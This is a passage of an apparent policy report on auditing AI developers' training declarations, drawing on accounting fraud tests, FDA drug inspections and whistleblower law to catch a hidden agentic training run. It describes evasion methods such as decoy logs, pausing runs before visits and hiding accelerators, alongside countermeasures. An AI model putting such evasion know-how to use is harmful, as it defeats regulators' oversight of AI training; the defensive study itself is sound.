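A company's ledger consists of journal entries, each recording an amount moving between accounts. A manager who wants to invent revenue has to get a false entry into the ledger or adjust the totals afterwards. *AS 2401* therefore requires auditors to examine journal entries and other adjustments for signs of fraud. The PCAOB describes features that fraudulent entries often share. They may involve rarely used accounts, come from someone who doesn't normally make entries, appear at the end of the period with little explanation, or contain round numbers. Auditors can filter the whole ledger for these features and then look for the contract or delivery behind each entry they select.

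PCAOB's *Audit Focus Journal Entries* reports that inspectors continue to find "a large number of deficiencies" in auditors' testing of journal entries. Common ones include failing to check that the list of entries is complete and not testing any of the entries that met the auditor's own criteria for fraud, according to Auditor Liability Bulletin's *PCAOB Releases Audit Focus on Journal Entries* (2025). An auditor of training records would likewise gain little from flagging unusual jobs without examining them.

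Another way to search a ledger is to count first digits. In many sets of numbers that range from tens to millions, small first digits are more common than large ones. Benford's law gives the expected share of numbers that begin with the digit *d*:

P(*d*) = log₁₀(1 + 1/*d*)

About 30 per cent of the amounts should begin with 1 and fewer than 5 per cent with 9. The reason is easiest to see with an amount that grows at a steady rate. It has to double to get from 100 to 200 but grow by only a ninth to get from 900 to 1,000, so it spends longer with a first digit of 1. Someone inventing invoices may spread the first digits too evenly.

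Benford's law would be little help in finding one false training record. Engineers tend to request a few standard numbers of accelerators, such as 64 or 512, so genuine job sizes need not follow the law. Accelerator-hours vary more widely and might follow it, but one false entry among 2,000 changes the share of any first digit by at most 0.05 percentage points, while chance alone typically moves the share of 1s by about one percentage point. The test is better suited to catching a developer that has invented hundreds of jobs.

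Fraud scores, including Beneish's M-score and the F-score of Dechow and colleagues, combine warning signs from across a company's accounts, such as profits that don't turn into cash or unpaid customer bills that grow faster than sales. The F-score classified about 64 per cent of companies correctly in its developers' own test. If nearly all the companies were honest, as is usual in such data, the score must have wrongly flagged about a third of the honest ones.

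Beneish and Vorst compared seven fraud models in *The Cost of Fraud Prediction Errors* and found that even the best raised more than 100 false alarms for every fraud they caught. They judged all seven too costly for auditors. According to the Kelley School of Business, where Beneish teaches, newer models caught nearly twice the share of frauds that the M-score did, but raised many more false alarms. Beneish and Vorst concluded that the M-score was among the few models that benefited investors, though this result deserves some caution because Beneish invented the M-score. A machine-learning model also has to learn from frauds already caught, and success on past years doesn't show that it will detect next year's methods of fraud.

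### Why most flags are wrong

False alarms outnumber real frauds even when a test is fairly accurate, because most records are true. Suppose that 1 per cent of the 2,000 jobs in the running example have false records, and that a test catches 70 per cent of false records and wrongly flags 5 per cent of true ones:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| False records | 14 | 6 | 20 |
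| True records | 99 | 1,881 | 1,980 |
| Total | 113 | 1,887 | 2,000 |

Only 14 of the 113 flags are right, or about one in eight. The general formula divides the rate of correct flags by the rate of all flags:

(0.01 × 0.70) / (0.01 × 0.70 + 0.99 × 0.05) = 12%

If only the one hidden run is mislabelled, the same test produces about 100 false alarms and still has a 30 per cent chance of missing that run. Checking the flagged jobs at 20 hours each would take one person about a year.

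The auditor could use a stricter threshold. If it caught 40 per cent of false records and flagged 0.5 per cent of true ones, it would flag eight of the 20 false records and about ten true ones. Nearly half the flags would be correct, but the test would miss 12 false records. The auditor could also run a second, independent test on the jobs flagged at the original threshold. If that test caught 90 per cent of false records and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of true ones, about 13 false records and five true ones would remain flagged. The two tests may not be independent, however, because a single hardware fault could make a true record fail both.

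The FDA had an easier task in one respect, because it was judging laboratories and could combine evidence from dozens of matching curves and several split studies at the same laboratory. If a developer falsifies only one run, the auditor has no such body of evidence. A flag on one training job should therefore lead to questions and a closer examination before anyone makes an accusation.

### What to compare in training logs

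Training programs produce plenty of numbers to search. At each step, meaning one adjustment of the weights, the program can record the loss (its measure of the model's error), the time taken and the amount of data processed. The loss usually falls over a run but jumps about from step to step, because each step uses different examples. Several signs might point to a fabricated or altered log:

| Sign | Possible falsification | Possible innocent cause |
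|---|---|---|
| Two loss curves share the same small jumps | Someone copied one from the other | Both jobs used the same checkpoint, data order and random settings |
| The loss falls without any jumps | Someone generated the curve from a formula | The software saved a smoothed average |
| The job processed data faster than its chips could | Someone invented the speed or understated the number of chips | Someone entered the wrong type of chip |
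| Step times stay even through a crash | Someone filled in the missing period | The software recorded only a daily average |

A repeated curve is weaker evidence of fabrication in AI training records than in a drug study, because an engineer can legitimately run the same training job twice, while two people almost never absorb a drug identically.

Auditors can also check whether the logged steps account for a job's full running time. The mathematics job described earlier ran for 216 hours on 64 accelerators. If its log contains 10,800 steps of 72 seconds each, the steps account for the whole period. If the steps took only 60 seconds each, they account for 180 hours, and the developer has to explain the other 36 hours, or 2,304 accelerator-hours. Saving checkpoints and recovering from the crash on 5 March would explain some of that time. But the job saved a checkpoint every 12 hours, so the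 crash could have destroyed at most about 12 hours of work.

These signs follow from how training works, but no one has measured how often they detect fabrication, and the detection rates for clinical trials and company accounts can't be carried over to them. Before relying on such tests, an auditor would need to try them on many genuine logs to see how often they give false alarms, and on disguised false logs, like those suggested earlier for testing examiners, to see how many they catch.

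A search for invented data may find nothing wrong with the mislabelled run in the running example, because its description is false but its numbers may all be real. The auditor would need to compare it with other jobs that have the same label. Agentic attempts vary greatly in length and often have to wait for tools, so their step times could be more uneven than those of training on short mathematics problems. The FDA makes a similar comparison when it uses other laboratories' studies of the same drug, but comparing training runs is less reliable when permitted and forbidden training look alike. For example, permitted reinforcement learning on long written answers might also have uneven step times.

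### A real log from a different job

A capable forger can use real data. The developer could run a permitted mathematics job and present its log as the record of the hidden agentic run. The noise, digits and step times would look natural because they came from real training. Contract laboratories have done the same by measuring real blood and attaching the results to the wrong volunteer. Schütz lists a version in which the laboratory analyses spare samples from another study. The FDA could recognise reused blood when it had both copies of the curve. An auditor who holds the logs of every job could likewise spot a log that appears twice, but not one from a decoy job that the developer ran only for this purpose.

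If auditors published every test, a forger could run the decoy's log through them before handing it over. Auditors should therefore keep some tests secret and change them from year to year, much as they would not reveal which jobs they plan to sample.

The decoy's log would still have to match the saved checkpoints. If the developer paired it with checkpoints from the hidden agentic run, re-running a segment should expose the mismatch. The developer could avoid that by submitting the decoy's own checkpoints too. Every entry about the decoy's training would then be true, but the records would omit the agentic run, and the auditor would need an independent meter to look for it.

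## Inspecting on site, with and without notice

The tests so far use records that the developer hands over and figures from its suppliers. A developer can prepare for those tests by running a decoy job. On a visit, an auditor can also see material nobody prepared for an audit, such as files awaiting deletion, and can watch work in progress. Drug inspectors have exposed many false records this way. They almost always arrive at American plants without warning, but the FDA has not published a measurement of how much the surprise helps.

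### Searching a drug laboratory

In an ordinary FDA inspection, inspectors arrive during working hours, ask for the most senior person responsible for the site and show their credentials. They then examine the production floor, review procedures and records, and discuss their findings with the firm every day. This account comes from *FDA official* (Eglovitch, 2026), a report of a talk by Ivy Sweeney, a deputy director in the agency's drug inspectorate.

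At the end of an inspection, inspectors may leave a Form 483, which lists conditions that in their judgment may break the law. The firm can reply, so the form is not a final finding. *FDA Form 483s From India* (Brennan, 2015) reviewed 50 of these forms from the previous two years. Most observations were about ordinary lapses in paperwork or procedure, but some described falsification and how inspectors noticed it.

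An inspector who suspects false records should go to the laboratory before meeting the managers, because analysts can hide evidence while the managers talk. At Apotex Research, inspectors arrived in time to see a microbiologist using a black marker to change the dates on used test plates, which made it look as if the laboratory had done a test earlier.

The inspector then compares the paper records with the electronic originals. The inspector picks a printed result, opens the data file behind it on the instrument's computer, and lists every other file the instrument created that day. If the paper shows two injections and the computer has files for five, the laboratory has to explain the other three. Paper records can also contradict each other. At Aarti Drugs, batch records listed one employee as doing manual work on two products at the same time.

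The inspector then reads the audit trails to see whether anyone deleted, renamed or reprocessed a file. Aarti's analysts had set their software to overwrite earlier chromatography data, which deleted the original results. At a Sun Pharmaceutical site, the laboratory software had six generic accounts whose users could change sample weights and delete test values, so the inspector couldn't trace a change to a person.

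Some evidence never enters the official system, so inspectors also search desks, drawers and bins. At another Sun site, they found scrap paper with what looked like data from several batches. At a Mylan plant, staff wrote original data in erasable marker on laminated sheets, and some of it appeared to have been overwritten with new figures.

At about 8:19 one morning in 2024, inspectors at a Granules factory in India saw three trucks full of scrap leaving the site. They found torn balance printouts and handwritten worksheets with signatures and dates inside, according to the Form 483 quoted at length by Redica, a company that sells data on inspections. Some of the writing was in blue indelible ink, which the firm's procedure required for official records. In the quality-control laboratory, cleaners were removing a large black bag that held more torn printouts.

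Redica calls these findings strikingly similar to those from a 2022 inspection of Intas Pharmaceuticals' plant in Ahmedabad, which made chemotherapy drugs. That inspection team included one of the same investigators and also reported several serious problems with data integrity. The FDA later sent Intas a warning letter and put it on import alert, which lets officials detain a firm's products at the border.

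People throw away drafts and spoiled copies, so a torn worksheet doesn't prove fraud. The inspector has to identify the sample and the time of the test, then look for the same test in the official file. If the file has a different result for that test, or none, the firm has to explain a serious discrepancy. An inspector who only sampled the official files or searched them statistically would not have found the scraps.

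Inspectors should question staff separately, before colleagues can agree on a story. At Cadila Healthcare, an inspector questioned more than five employees several times before a vice president said that a missing incident report was at an employee's home. Language barriers make these interviews harder abroad. GAO found that the FDA relied on translators supplied by the factory under inspection, and investigators doubted the accuracy of what they heard. The FDA planned to test independent interpreters, but in July 2025 it told GAO that it couldn't begin without more resources.

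Inspectors also need to watch records being copied. Brennan writes that someone at Akorn India altered an air-sampling report while photocopying it for the FDA. Inspectors can prevent this by photographing a record before letting it out of their sight.

### Inspectors who find nothing

A visit can also miss falsification. Earlier inspections of Able Laboratories, an American maker of generic drugs, had not detected the false records that came to light in 2005.

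The House Energy and Commerce Committee (2024) examined a decade of FDA inspections in India and China by inspectors with at least ten visits to either country. Sixteen inspectors found problems on every one of their visits to India, more than 325 in total. Two others made 24 visits there between them and never found a problem. One inspector found nothing wrong on 20 of 23 visits to China, but found problems on almost half of their visits in the United States in the same period.

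The committee compared these results with those of three inspectors known for thoroughness, who found no problems in at most 9.5 per cent of their inspections in India. If clean plants were that rare, 24 clean visits in a row would be practically impossible. The committee suspected large differences in inspectors' skill and thoroughness, and said it was also considering bribery as an explanation. The FDA doesn't assign inspectors to plants at random, so some may have visited better plants, but that could hardly explain the whole gap. A clean report from an inspector whose thoroughness is unknown is therefore weak evidence that a plant is honest.

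### What the FDA knows about notice

Foreign drug plants have had up to 12 weeks' notice of an inspection, according to GAO, which warned that this may give them time to fix problems before inspectors arrive. *The FDA Drug Inspectorate Updates* (Sweeney, 2025) lists the FDA's practical reasons for giving notice: visas, travel, translators, staff safety, the high cost of foreign inspections, and the need to have the right people and records available. *US FDA Plans to Increase the Number of Surprise Foreign Inspections* (2025), by the law firm Sidley, adds that the agency's statutory power to inspect doesn't apply abroad, so it usually coordinates with local authorities beforehand.

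From January 2014 to August 2015, the FDA cut its notice for inspections in India to one business day or less. The journalist Katherine Eban tells the best-known story from this period in a book extract quoted on the blog Chemjobber. Two inspectors planned a surprise visit to a plant on a Monday, feared the plant had heard about it, and went on the Sunday instead. They found dozens of workers backdating documents, and a notebook listing the documents the workers still had to fabricate before the inspectors came.

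This is one anecdote, but it shows how easily word of a surprise inspection can leak. The plant evidently expected the visit on Monday and might have finished the backdating by then. GAO reports that the FDA later stopped involving plants in its travel arrangements, such as visas and hotel reservations, which would have removed one way for plants to learn of a visit.

The FDA told GAO that it ended the initiative because it lacked a sufficient protocol or evaluation criteria for a programme limited to one country, and because it needed to analyse the data it had already collected. So about twenty months of short-notice visits produced striking stories but no published estimate of the effect of short notice.

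The second attempt had a better design. Congress told the FDA to run a pilot in India and China, and Citeline's *US FDA Takes A Scientific Look At Hot-Button Issue* reported that the agency would use a statistical model for a controlled comparison of announced and unannounced visits. The pilot began in India in March 2022. According to Pharmaceutical Processing World's *FDA ordered to ramp up unannounced foreign inspections*, the FDA is supposed to compare the number and type of violations as well as the costs, and send Congress a final report within 180 days of the pilot's end.

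The pilot has progressed slowly. The FDA gave GAO an April 2023 evaluation of the first phase in India, but GAO's public update doesn't include the results. In January 2025 the agency was still evaluating interim results, according to Pharma Manufacturing's *FDA’s inspections of foreign drug manufacturers remain challenged*. It reportedly paused the pilot that April after laying off many of the people who arranged travel (Eglovitch and Mezher, 2025, *FDA to expand unannounced foreign inspections after Trump executive order*). Sweeney put the pilot at about 61 per cent complete in October 2025 and about 62 per cent the following March.

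### More surprise visits since 2025

In May 2025, without waiting for the pilot's results, the FDA announced that it would expand unannounced inspections abroad. It said that it had found serious deficiencies at foreign sites "more than twice as often" as at American ones, even though foreign firms had received advance warning. That figure can't show the effect of surprise, because it compares foreign sites with American ones rather than unannounced inspections with announced ones. Foreign and American plants may also differ in their products, their management, and how the FDA chose them for inspection.

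Whether foreign or domestic sites look worse depends on the year and the measure. A study led by Emily Cuddy, an economist at Duke University, found that in 2019 the FDA found problems serious enough for official action in 14 per cent of domestic inspections and 9 per cent of foreign ones (Eglovitch, 2023, *FDA’s lack of onsite inspections may have compromised drug quality, study says*). A more recent study, which also counted minor problems, reported problems in 61.9 per cent of foreign inspections and 49.3 per cent of domestic ones. Its press release, EIN Presswire's *FDA Foreign Inspection Gap Grows as U.S. Drug Imports Surge*, suggests that inspectors will find even more on surprise visits, which is plausible but untested.

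By August 2026 the share of surprise visits had risen sharply, according to two FDA officials, Miller and Zeta, in *Investing in FDA’s Inspectional Enterprise*. The agency's India office made 47 per cent of its inspections unannounced in the 2025 financial year and 87 per cent in the 2026 year to date. In the China office, the share rose from 19 to 61 per cent. Multiplying these shares by the total inspections gives a less dramatic picture:

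| Office and financial year | All inspections | Unannounced, about | Announced, about |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, 2025 | 139 | 65 | 74 |
| India, 2026 to date | 76 | 66 | 10 |
| China, 2025 | 192 | 36 | 156 |
| China, 2026 to date | 114 | 70 | 44 |

In India the number of unannounced visits had hardly changed by August. Their share of all visits rose mostly because the office made far fewer announced ones. In China the number of unannounced visits nearly doubled. Miller and Zeta call unannounced visits a more effective tool but don't compare what the two kinds of visit found.

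A fair comparison would take a lot of visits. In the 2024 financial year, about 13 per cent of inspections in India and 7 per cent in China ended in a finding that called for official action, going by figures in Eglovitch (2025), in *FDA’s drug quality report notes ‘significant’ uptick in inspections since pandemic*. Suppose that the rate is 10 per cent with notice and 15 per cent without. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the FDA would need this many visits of each kind:

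*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) / 0.05² ≈ 680

That makes about 1,360 visits, or four years' work for the two offices at their 2025 pace. If surprise doubled the rate to 20 per cent, about 200 visits of each kind would be enough. Differences between inspectors would blur the comparison further unless the same inspectors made both kinds of visit.

The case for unannounced inspections currently rests mainly on reasoning. Twelve weeks' notice gives a firm time to shred papers and rehearse answers. Announced inspections can still be useful, because some problems, such as a missing test or an untrained workforce, are hard to conceal even in 12 weeks.

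### Asking for records from a distance

The pandemic forced the FDA to rely on alternatives to visits. From March to October 2020 it made three foreign inspections, compared with more than 600 in the same months of each of the two previous years. Instead, it asked firms for records, watched live video of factories, tested drugs and used other regulators' inspection reports.

Cuddy and colleagues studied inspections from 2012 to 2022 and found that the longer a plant had gone without one, the less likely it was to comply with the rules. The share of inspections that called for official action also doubled between 2019 and 2021, both in the United States and abroad. The choice of plants, rather than the lack of inspections, may explain much of this rise, because the plants that the FDA still visited were nearly twice as likely as the others to have a history of problems. The FDA announced all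 its inspections from July 2020, so the findings are further evidence that inspectors can find serious problems at plants that expect them.

The FDA has continued to request records since its visits resumed. These requests led to eight of the 13 warning letters to sites in China in the 2024 financial year, and to more than 60 per cent of that year's quality-related additions to the import alert list, Eglovitch reports. For some makers of active ingredients, the most likely reason for an import alert was that they hadn't answered a request. In June 2026 the FDA sent warning letters to nine makers, in seven countries, of products containing talc, based on their replies to such requests, according to National Law Review's *At the Half* (2026).

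These results show that many firms will send in incriminating records, probably because they don't realise that something is missing or have nothing better to send, but a careful forger would not. The same article describes a contract laboratory that had systematically destroyed and backdated records, and a laboratory like that can answer a request with a file that looks excellent. GAO concluded that remote tools are no substitute for a routine inspection. GAO's *Drug Safety* (2024) adds that the FDA planned to keep remote assessments mainly for targeted use.

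An auditor of training records could use requests in the same way, to check every year that the required records exist and make sense. A request takes little enough work that the auditor can send one to every developer, and a developer that fails to answer gives the auditor a reason to visit.

### Visiting a training cluster

The hypothetical visit below follows the order of a drug laboratory inspection. The inspectors split into two groups and arrive at the same time, one at the data centre and the other at the office where the cluster's administrators work. If they went only to the data centre, they would see rows of running machines while someone elsewhere could stop jobs and delete files.

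The inspectors first have an administrator list every program running on every machine, taking the list from the machines themselves, while an inspector watches and records the screen. They then compare this list with the scheduler's. A training job that an engineer started by logging in to a machine directly would be only on the first list.

Next, the inspectors pick several active jobs and look at what each one is doing. In the running example, the developer has labelled its agentic run as an evaluation of a finished model. Evaluating a model doesn't require changing its weights. If the inspectors see this job saving new checkpoints, and its latest attempts use forty tool calls each, the developer will struggle to explain the label. The developer could easily falsify the description in the record, but the job still has to do the forbidden work to be useful.

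The inspectors then copy the evidence that could change or disappear soonest:

| Evidence | How it could disappear | What the inspectors take |
|---|---|---|
| List of running programs | A job stops | A dated copy, within minutes of arrival |
| Settings of running jobs | An engineer edits the file | The current file and its change history |
| Scheduler's database and audit trail | An administrator deletes entries | A full copy |
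| List of stored files, including temporary folders | Software clears old files automatically | Names, sizes, owners and dates, with a stop on all deletion |
| Checkpoints | The next save overwrites them | A hash of each one, with a few full copies sealed on site |
| Messages about the chosen jobs | The system deletes them after a set time | Copies for the relevant dates |

An inspector watches each copy being made, hashes it on the spot and gives the developer the hash, so that neither side can later alter the copy unnoticed.

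After the visit, the auditor can do the slower work of matching every folder of checkpoints with a declared job and searching temporary folders and personal directories for logs that never reached the official record. Such logs are the closest equivalent to the scraps in the truck, and they need the same caution. Engineers constantly delete failed runs, so a deleted folder matters only if it contradicts the declaration.

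During the copying, inspectors separately interview the engineer who submitted a job, the person who approved it and an administrator. They ask each to describe the job before showing anyone the record. Someone who approved a real evaluation should be able to say which model it tested and what the team did with the result. Small disagreements are normal, but if the approver has never heard of the job, the signature on its record is no evidence that they reviewed it.

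### What surprise adds when logs are electronic

Backdating a room full of paper records takes dozens of people a weekend, but an administrator can delete a log remotely in seconds, perhaps after the inspectors have arrived. An hour's notice may therefore be as useful as 12 weeks' notice to a developer that only wants to delete evidence. Forging replacement records takes longer because the checkpoints, settings and measurements all have to agree.

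Surprise inspections are therefore a poor way to protect old records, and sending daily hashes to an outsider works better. Surprise helps more with work that the developer never recorded, or that it described falsely from the start. A developer given notice could save a checkpoint of the hidden run, stop it the evening before the visit and restart it after the inspectors leave, losing only about a day. Inspectors who arrive unannounced may catch the run under way.

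The chance of catching it depends on how long the run lasts. If it lasts *d* days and inspectors make *n* visits on independently chosen random days, the chance that at least one visit falls during the run is:

1 − (1 − *d*/365)ⁿ

The hidden run of 100,000 accelerator-hours could take a few days or half a year:

| Accelerators used | Length of run | 1 visit | 4 visits | 12 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
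| 1,200 | 3.5 days | 1% | 4% | 11% |
| 100 | 6 weeks | 11% | 38% | 77% |
| 24 | 25 weeks | 48% | 93% | over 99% |

These figures assume that the inspectors always recognise the run when they see it, so the real chances are lower. Even so, the table shows why visits and meters work well together. A run on 24 accelerators is small enough to hide within a 2 per cent error in a weekly meter reading, but it lasts so long that at least one of four surprise visits would probably coincide with it. An undeclared run on the whole cluster would almost certainly be over before anyone visited, but it would leave a large gap between the metered and declared hours.

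A developer might stop a training run when inspectors arrive. A sealed power meter that records every minute would show a sudden drop at that time, so the inspectors should read it before they ask any questions. They could then ask which job ended and why.

An auditor could also check records without notice and without travelling. The developer could provide a permanent read-only account, which the auditor would use to copy the scheduler's database and the list of running programs at random times, even every day. But the account would show only what the developer's software reports. To check for omissions, inspectors visiting the data centre could pick 20 accelerators at random on the floor and confirm that each one appears in the account. If the developer had hidden 100 of its 1,200 accelerators from the account, the chance of picking at least one of them would be more than 80 per cent.

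### Cost, secrets and security

Visits are expensive, and the FDA struggles to staff them. It made 36 per cent fewer inspections in the 2023 financial year than in 2019, partly because it had too few investigators, and GAO lists travel and workload among the reasons they leave. One response is to shorten some visits. The agency began testing one-day assessments in April 2026 and had completed about 46 by late that month, most of them with no action needed, according to FDA (2026). Some lasted longer because inspectors found significant problems. The agency doesn't use these visits for its riskier or more complex plants, so the pilot can't show whether one day is enough to detect sophisticated concealment.

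Inspectors should get more done in a day at a training cluster, because they can copy the logs and study them later. Twelve one-day visits a year by a team of four would take 48 working days of staff time, about as much as examining 19 jobs at 20 hours each. A regulator with only a few large clusters to watch could manage that. Visiting every small company that fine-tunes a model this often would be wasteful, and a records request would usually be enough for them.

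Developers will also reasonably object that inspectors could leak trade secrets. A leak could do more harm here than in drug manufacturing, because a rival with a stolen checkpoint has the model itself, while one with a stolen batch record still has to build a factory. Inspectors can reduce the risk by taking away only hashes, logs and lists of files, and by reading code and opening checkpoints on a secured computer at the site. Some risk will remain, because someone has to see the training tasks to tell whether a job is agentic, and those tasks may be among the developer's most valuable secrets.

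The security objection applies particularly to unannounced inspections. A well-run data centre trains its guards to turn away strangers who arrive without an appointment and ask for access to the machines, and a spy could pose as an inspector. The regulator could give the developer a list of approved inspectors in advance without saying when they will come, and the guard could confirm their identity by calling a number already on file. Inspectors could also agree not to connect their own devices and have the developer's staff type the commands. That protects the machines but makes it easier for the staff to show inspectors a false screen, so the power meter and the random check of accelerators become more important.

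None of these arrangements gives a regulator the right to enter a cluster in another country. Like the FDA abroad, it would need local authorities to approve the visit, and they might warn the developer. A regulator could require developers to obtain the host country's standing consent to unannounced visits before using a foreign cluster for any training the declaration covers.

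## Hearing from insiders, and estimating how much is never found

Testing records and searching a site reveal a falsification only if the auditor happens to look in the right place. Someone who took part in the falsification, or watched a colleague do it, can tell the auditor where to look. In the running example, a message naming the mislabelled job would spare the auditor hundreds of random draws.

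### How frauds come to light

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly asks its members how the frauds they worked on were discovered. For ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), each member described the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and ACFE could use 2,402 of the answers. Tips exposed 43 per cent of these frauds, internal auditors found 15 per cent, and external auditors found only about 2 per cent. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it.

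Just over half of the tips came from employees. About a third came from outside the organisation, mostly from customers and suppliers.

The survey covers only detected frauds, so it can't show how many are never found. It may also exaggerate the importance of tips, because investigating tips is a large part of many examiners' work. Most respondents were in-house examiners, and only 2 per cent were external auditors.

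The cases also differ from a false training declaration. Nine in ten involved employees stealing or misusing their employer's property, which the employer usually wants to stop. A false declaration benefits the employer, at least until someone finds out. Financial-statement fraud is a closer comparison, but it occurred in only 6 per cent of cases. The median misstatement was $1 million, and the median duration was 24 months, twice as long as for all frauds. Frauds by owners and executives lasted 23 months, and those by ordinary employees eight. So if senior managers at a developer ordered a false declaration, it could easily stand for two years, even if someone eventually exposed it.

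The fraudster had altered electronic documents in 28 per cent of cases, and had deleted transactions from the accounting system or left them out in 12 per cent. Omission isn't necessarily rarer, because investigators may find fewer of the frauds that leave no false document behind.

### Who exposes large corporate frauds

*Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales 2009, published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010) examines 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. The researchers drew the cases from shareholder lawsuits against companies with more than $750 million in assets, leaving out suits that looked frivolous. They read about 800 news articles per case to find out who first brought the fraud to light. For Enron, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street Journal*, not Sherron Watkins, the employee whom the press called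 the whistleblower.

Of the frauds that companies did not reveal through their own governance, employees exposed 17 per cent, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5 per cent. Journalists and industry regulators exposed 13 per cent each, auditors 10.5 per cent and the SEC 7 per cent. In the ACFE survey, employees' tips account for roughly 24 per cent of cases (55 per cent of 43 per cent). The two samples are very different, but in both, employees exposed more frauds than external auditors did.

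Money seems to make employees more willing to speak. Under the False Claims Act, someone who reports a fraud against the American government can receive 15 to 30 per cent of the money recovered. Such rewards are most likely in healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 per cent of the healthcare frauds in the sample and 14 per cent of those in other industries. Healthcare workers may also find fraud easier to notice, but the difference remained when Dyck and colleagues controlled for some industry characteristics. The whistleblowers who won such cases received $46.7 million on average.

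Most employees who speak up can't expect anything like that. Of those whose names became public, 82 per cent said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. The whistleblower stayed unnamed in 45 per cent of the employee cases. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave employees of listed companies legal protection against retaliation, but the study found no evidence that employees exposed more frauds afterwards. The sample ends in 2004, so it may have missed a slower effect.

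### The Ranbaxy case

Ranbaxy, one of India's largest drug makers, sold generic medicines in the United States and many other countries. In 2004 its head of research, Rajinder Kumar, asked a manager named Dinesh Thakur to check the data the company had given to regulators. According to Katherine Eban's 2013 account in *Fortune*, Thakur's team found invented data behind products sold in dozens of countries. Kumar took the findings to members of the board and later resigned. Thakur left in 2005 and wrote to the FDA that August, at first under a false name.

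Much of the falsification that Ranbaxy later admitted concerned stability tests, which show how long a medicine keeps its strength and purity. A manufacturer stores samples under controlled conditions and tests them at set intervals, perhaps every three months. When Ranbaxy's American subsidiary pleaded guilty, it admitted giving the FDA false dates for some of these tests. Ranbaxy had run them weeks or months later than reported. It ran some tests that should have been months apart on the same day or within a few days of each other. The subsidiary also admitted selling adulterated batches of several drugs, including the epilepsy medicine gabapentin.

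| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2004 | Thakur's team finds false data inside the company |
| August 2005 | Thakur contacts the FDA |
| 2006 | The FDA inspects Ranbaxy's plant at Paonta Sahib and sends a warning letter |
| 2007 | Federal agents search Ranbaxy's New Jersey offices; Thakur sues under the False Claims Act |
| September 2008 | The FDA blocks imports of more than 30 drugs from two Indian plants |
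| February 2009 | The FDA stops reviewing applications that rely on data from Paonta Sahib |
| January 2012 | Ranbaxy and the Justice Department file a consent decree, a court-supervised agreement to reform |
| May 2013 | The American subsidiary pleads guilty to seven felonies, and Ranbaxy pays $500 million |

The settlement came nearly eight years after Thakur's first message to the FDA, and he received about $48.6 million of it. Part of the delay is understandable, because an insider's account isn't proof and the government had to gather evidence in another country. But the FDA took three years to block the imports. In that time, an AI developer could train and replace several models, and might also delete the checkpoints that would confirm a tip.

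### Designing a channel for AI staff

Ranbaxy's managers had the findings in 2004 and could keep them inside the company. Under the FDA's current guidance, a firm that receives an internal tip about falsified records must investigate it within its documented quality system, no matter how or from whom the tip came, and must look for the root cause and correct it. The formal process matters because it creates records that an inspector can ask to see.

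AI developers need a similar rule because many people take their worries to a manager first. In the ACFE survey, 32 per cent of whistleblowers who didn't use a formal channel went to their direct supervisor. A supervisor who hears that a training record is false should have to enter the report in a numbered log that the outside auditor can read. A dishonest supervisor, who might even have ordered the false label, could still keep the report out of the log, so staff also need a way to reach the regulator directly.

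Insiders need legal protection against dismissal, but experience after Sarbanes-Oxley suggests that this may not be enough. Anonymity protects people before any retaliation occurs, though it is hard to preserve when only five engineers knew about a run. An anonymous web form with two-way messaging would let an investigator ask for details without learning a name. Confidentiality agreements are another obstacle, so the rules should state that staff may give the regulator job numbers, settings and messages despite them. Staff shouldn't need to take model weights, which would be dangerous if they leaked.

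ACFE reports that frauds at organisations with a hotline or similar channel lasted a median of 11 months, compared with 17 months at organisations without one. Organisations that set up hotlines probably have better controls in general, so the channel itself may account for only part of the difference.

The healthcare results support paying rewards too. AI engineers are well paid and often own shares in their employer, so a small payment would not offset what they could lose by reporting a fraud. A reward proportional to the fine could be large enough, but an engineer might then wait to report until the offence had grown. A guaranteed minimum for early reports would reduce that temptation. Rewards will also attract mistaken and malicious reports, so an auditor should treat a tip as a reason to examine a job, not as a finding.

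The person who receives a tip needs enough technical knowledge to understand it. The FDA invites people to email suspected data-integrity problems to the general inbox of its drug-information division, which also handles requests for copies of guidance documents. A tip about training might consist of a job number and the claim that version 3 of its reward configuration allowed 40 tool calls. Someone without technical knowledge could mistake that for a complaint about a software setting. The recipient should be able to tell within a day whether the claim, if true, would make the declaration false, and should have the power to order the developer to keep the relevant logs and checkpoints. An order covering a few hundred jobs instead of one would also make it harder for the developer to work out who sent the tip.

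### What the law protects in 2026

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect on 1 January 2026. It forbids developers of the models trained with the most computing power from retaliating against certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act. These employees may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to act. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

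These protections have two gaps for training records. They cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which may exclude an engineer who only builds training tasks. An older section of California's Labor Code protects more employees when they report suspected breaches of the law, but a false statement about training isn't always a breach. The 2026 act does prohibit materially false statements about whether a developer is following its own published safety framework, so it would cover a false statement about using agentic reinforcement learning if the developer had promised in that framework not to use it.

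European law is a better fit. The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to document their training methods and computing power, and to give the European Commission's AI Office the documentation on request. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has protected people, including contractors and former staff, who report breaches of the act. An employer that dismisses someone who made a report has to prove that it had another reason. The AI Office also runs an anonymous reporting tool.

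Neither the Californian act nor the directive provides for a reward. In the United States, an engineer might qualify for one under the False Claims Act if the developer used a false declaration to win a government contract. The SEC also pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties in larger cases, and an engineer could qualify if the developer had misled investors. Someone who exposed a false declaration to an AI regulator would receive no reward if no government contract or investors were involved.

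### When only a few people know

A developer could keep a forbidden run among very few people. Suppose that each person who knows about it has the same small chance of reporting it in a given year, and that they decide independently. If that chance is *p* and *k* people know, the chance of at least one report is 1 − (1 − *p*)*ᵏ*:

| People who know | Chance of a report, if each has a 2% chance of reporting | Chance of a report, if each has a 5% chance |
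|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6% | 14% |
| 10 | 18% | 40% |
| 30 | 45% | 79% |
| 100 | 87% | 99% |

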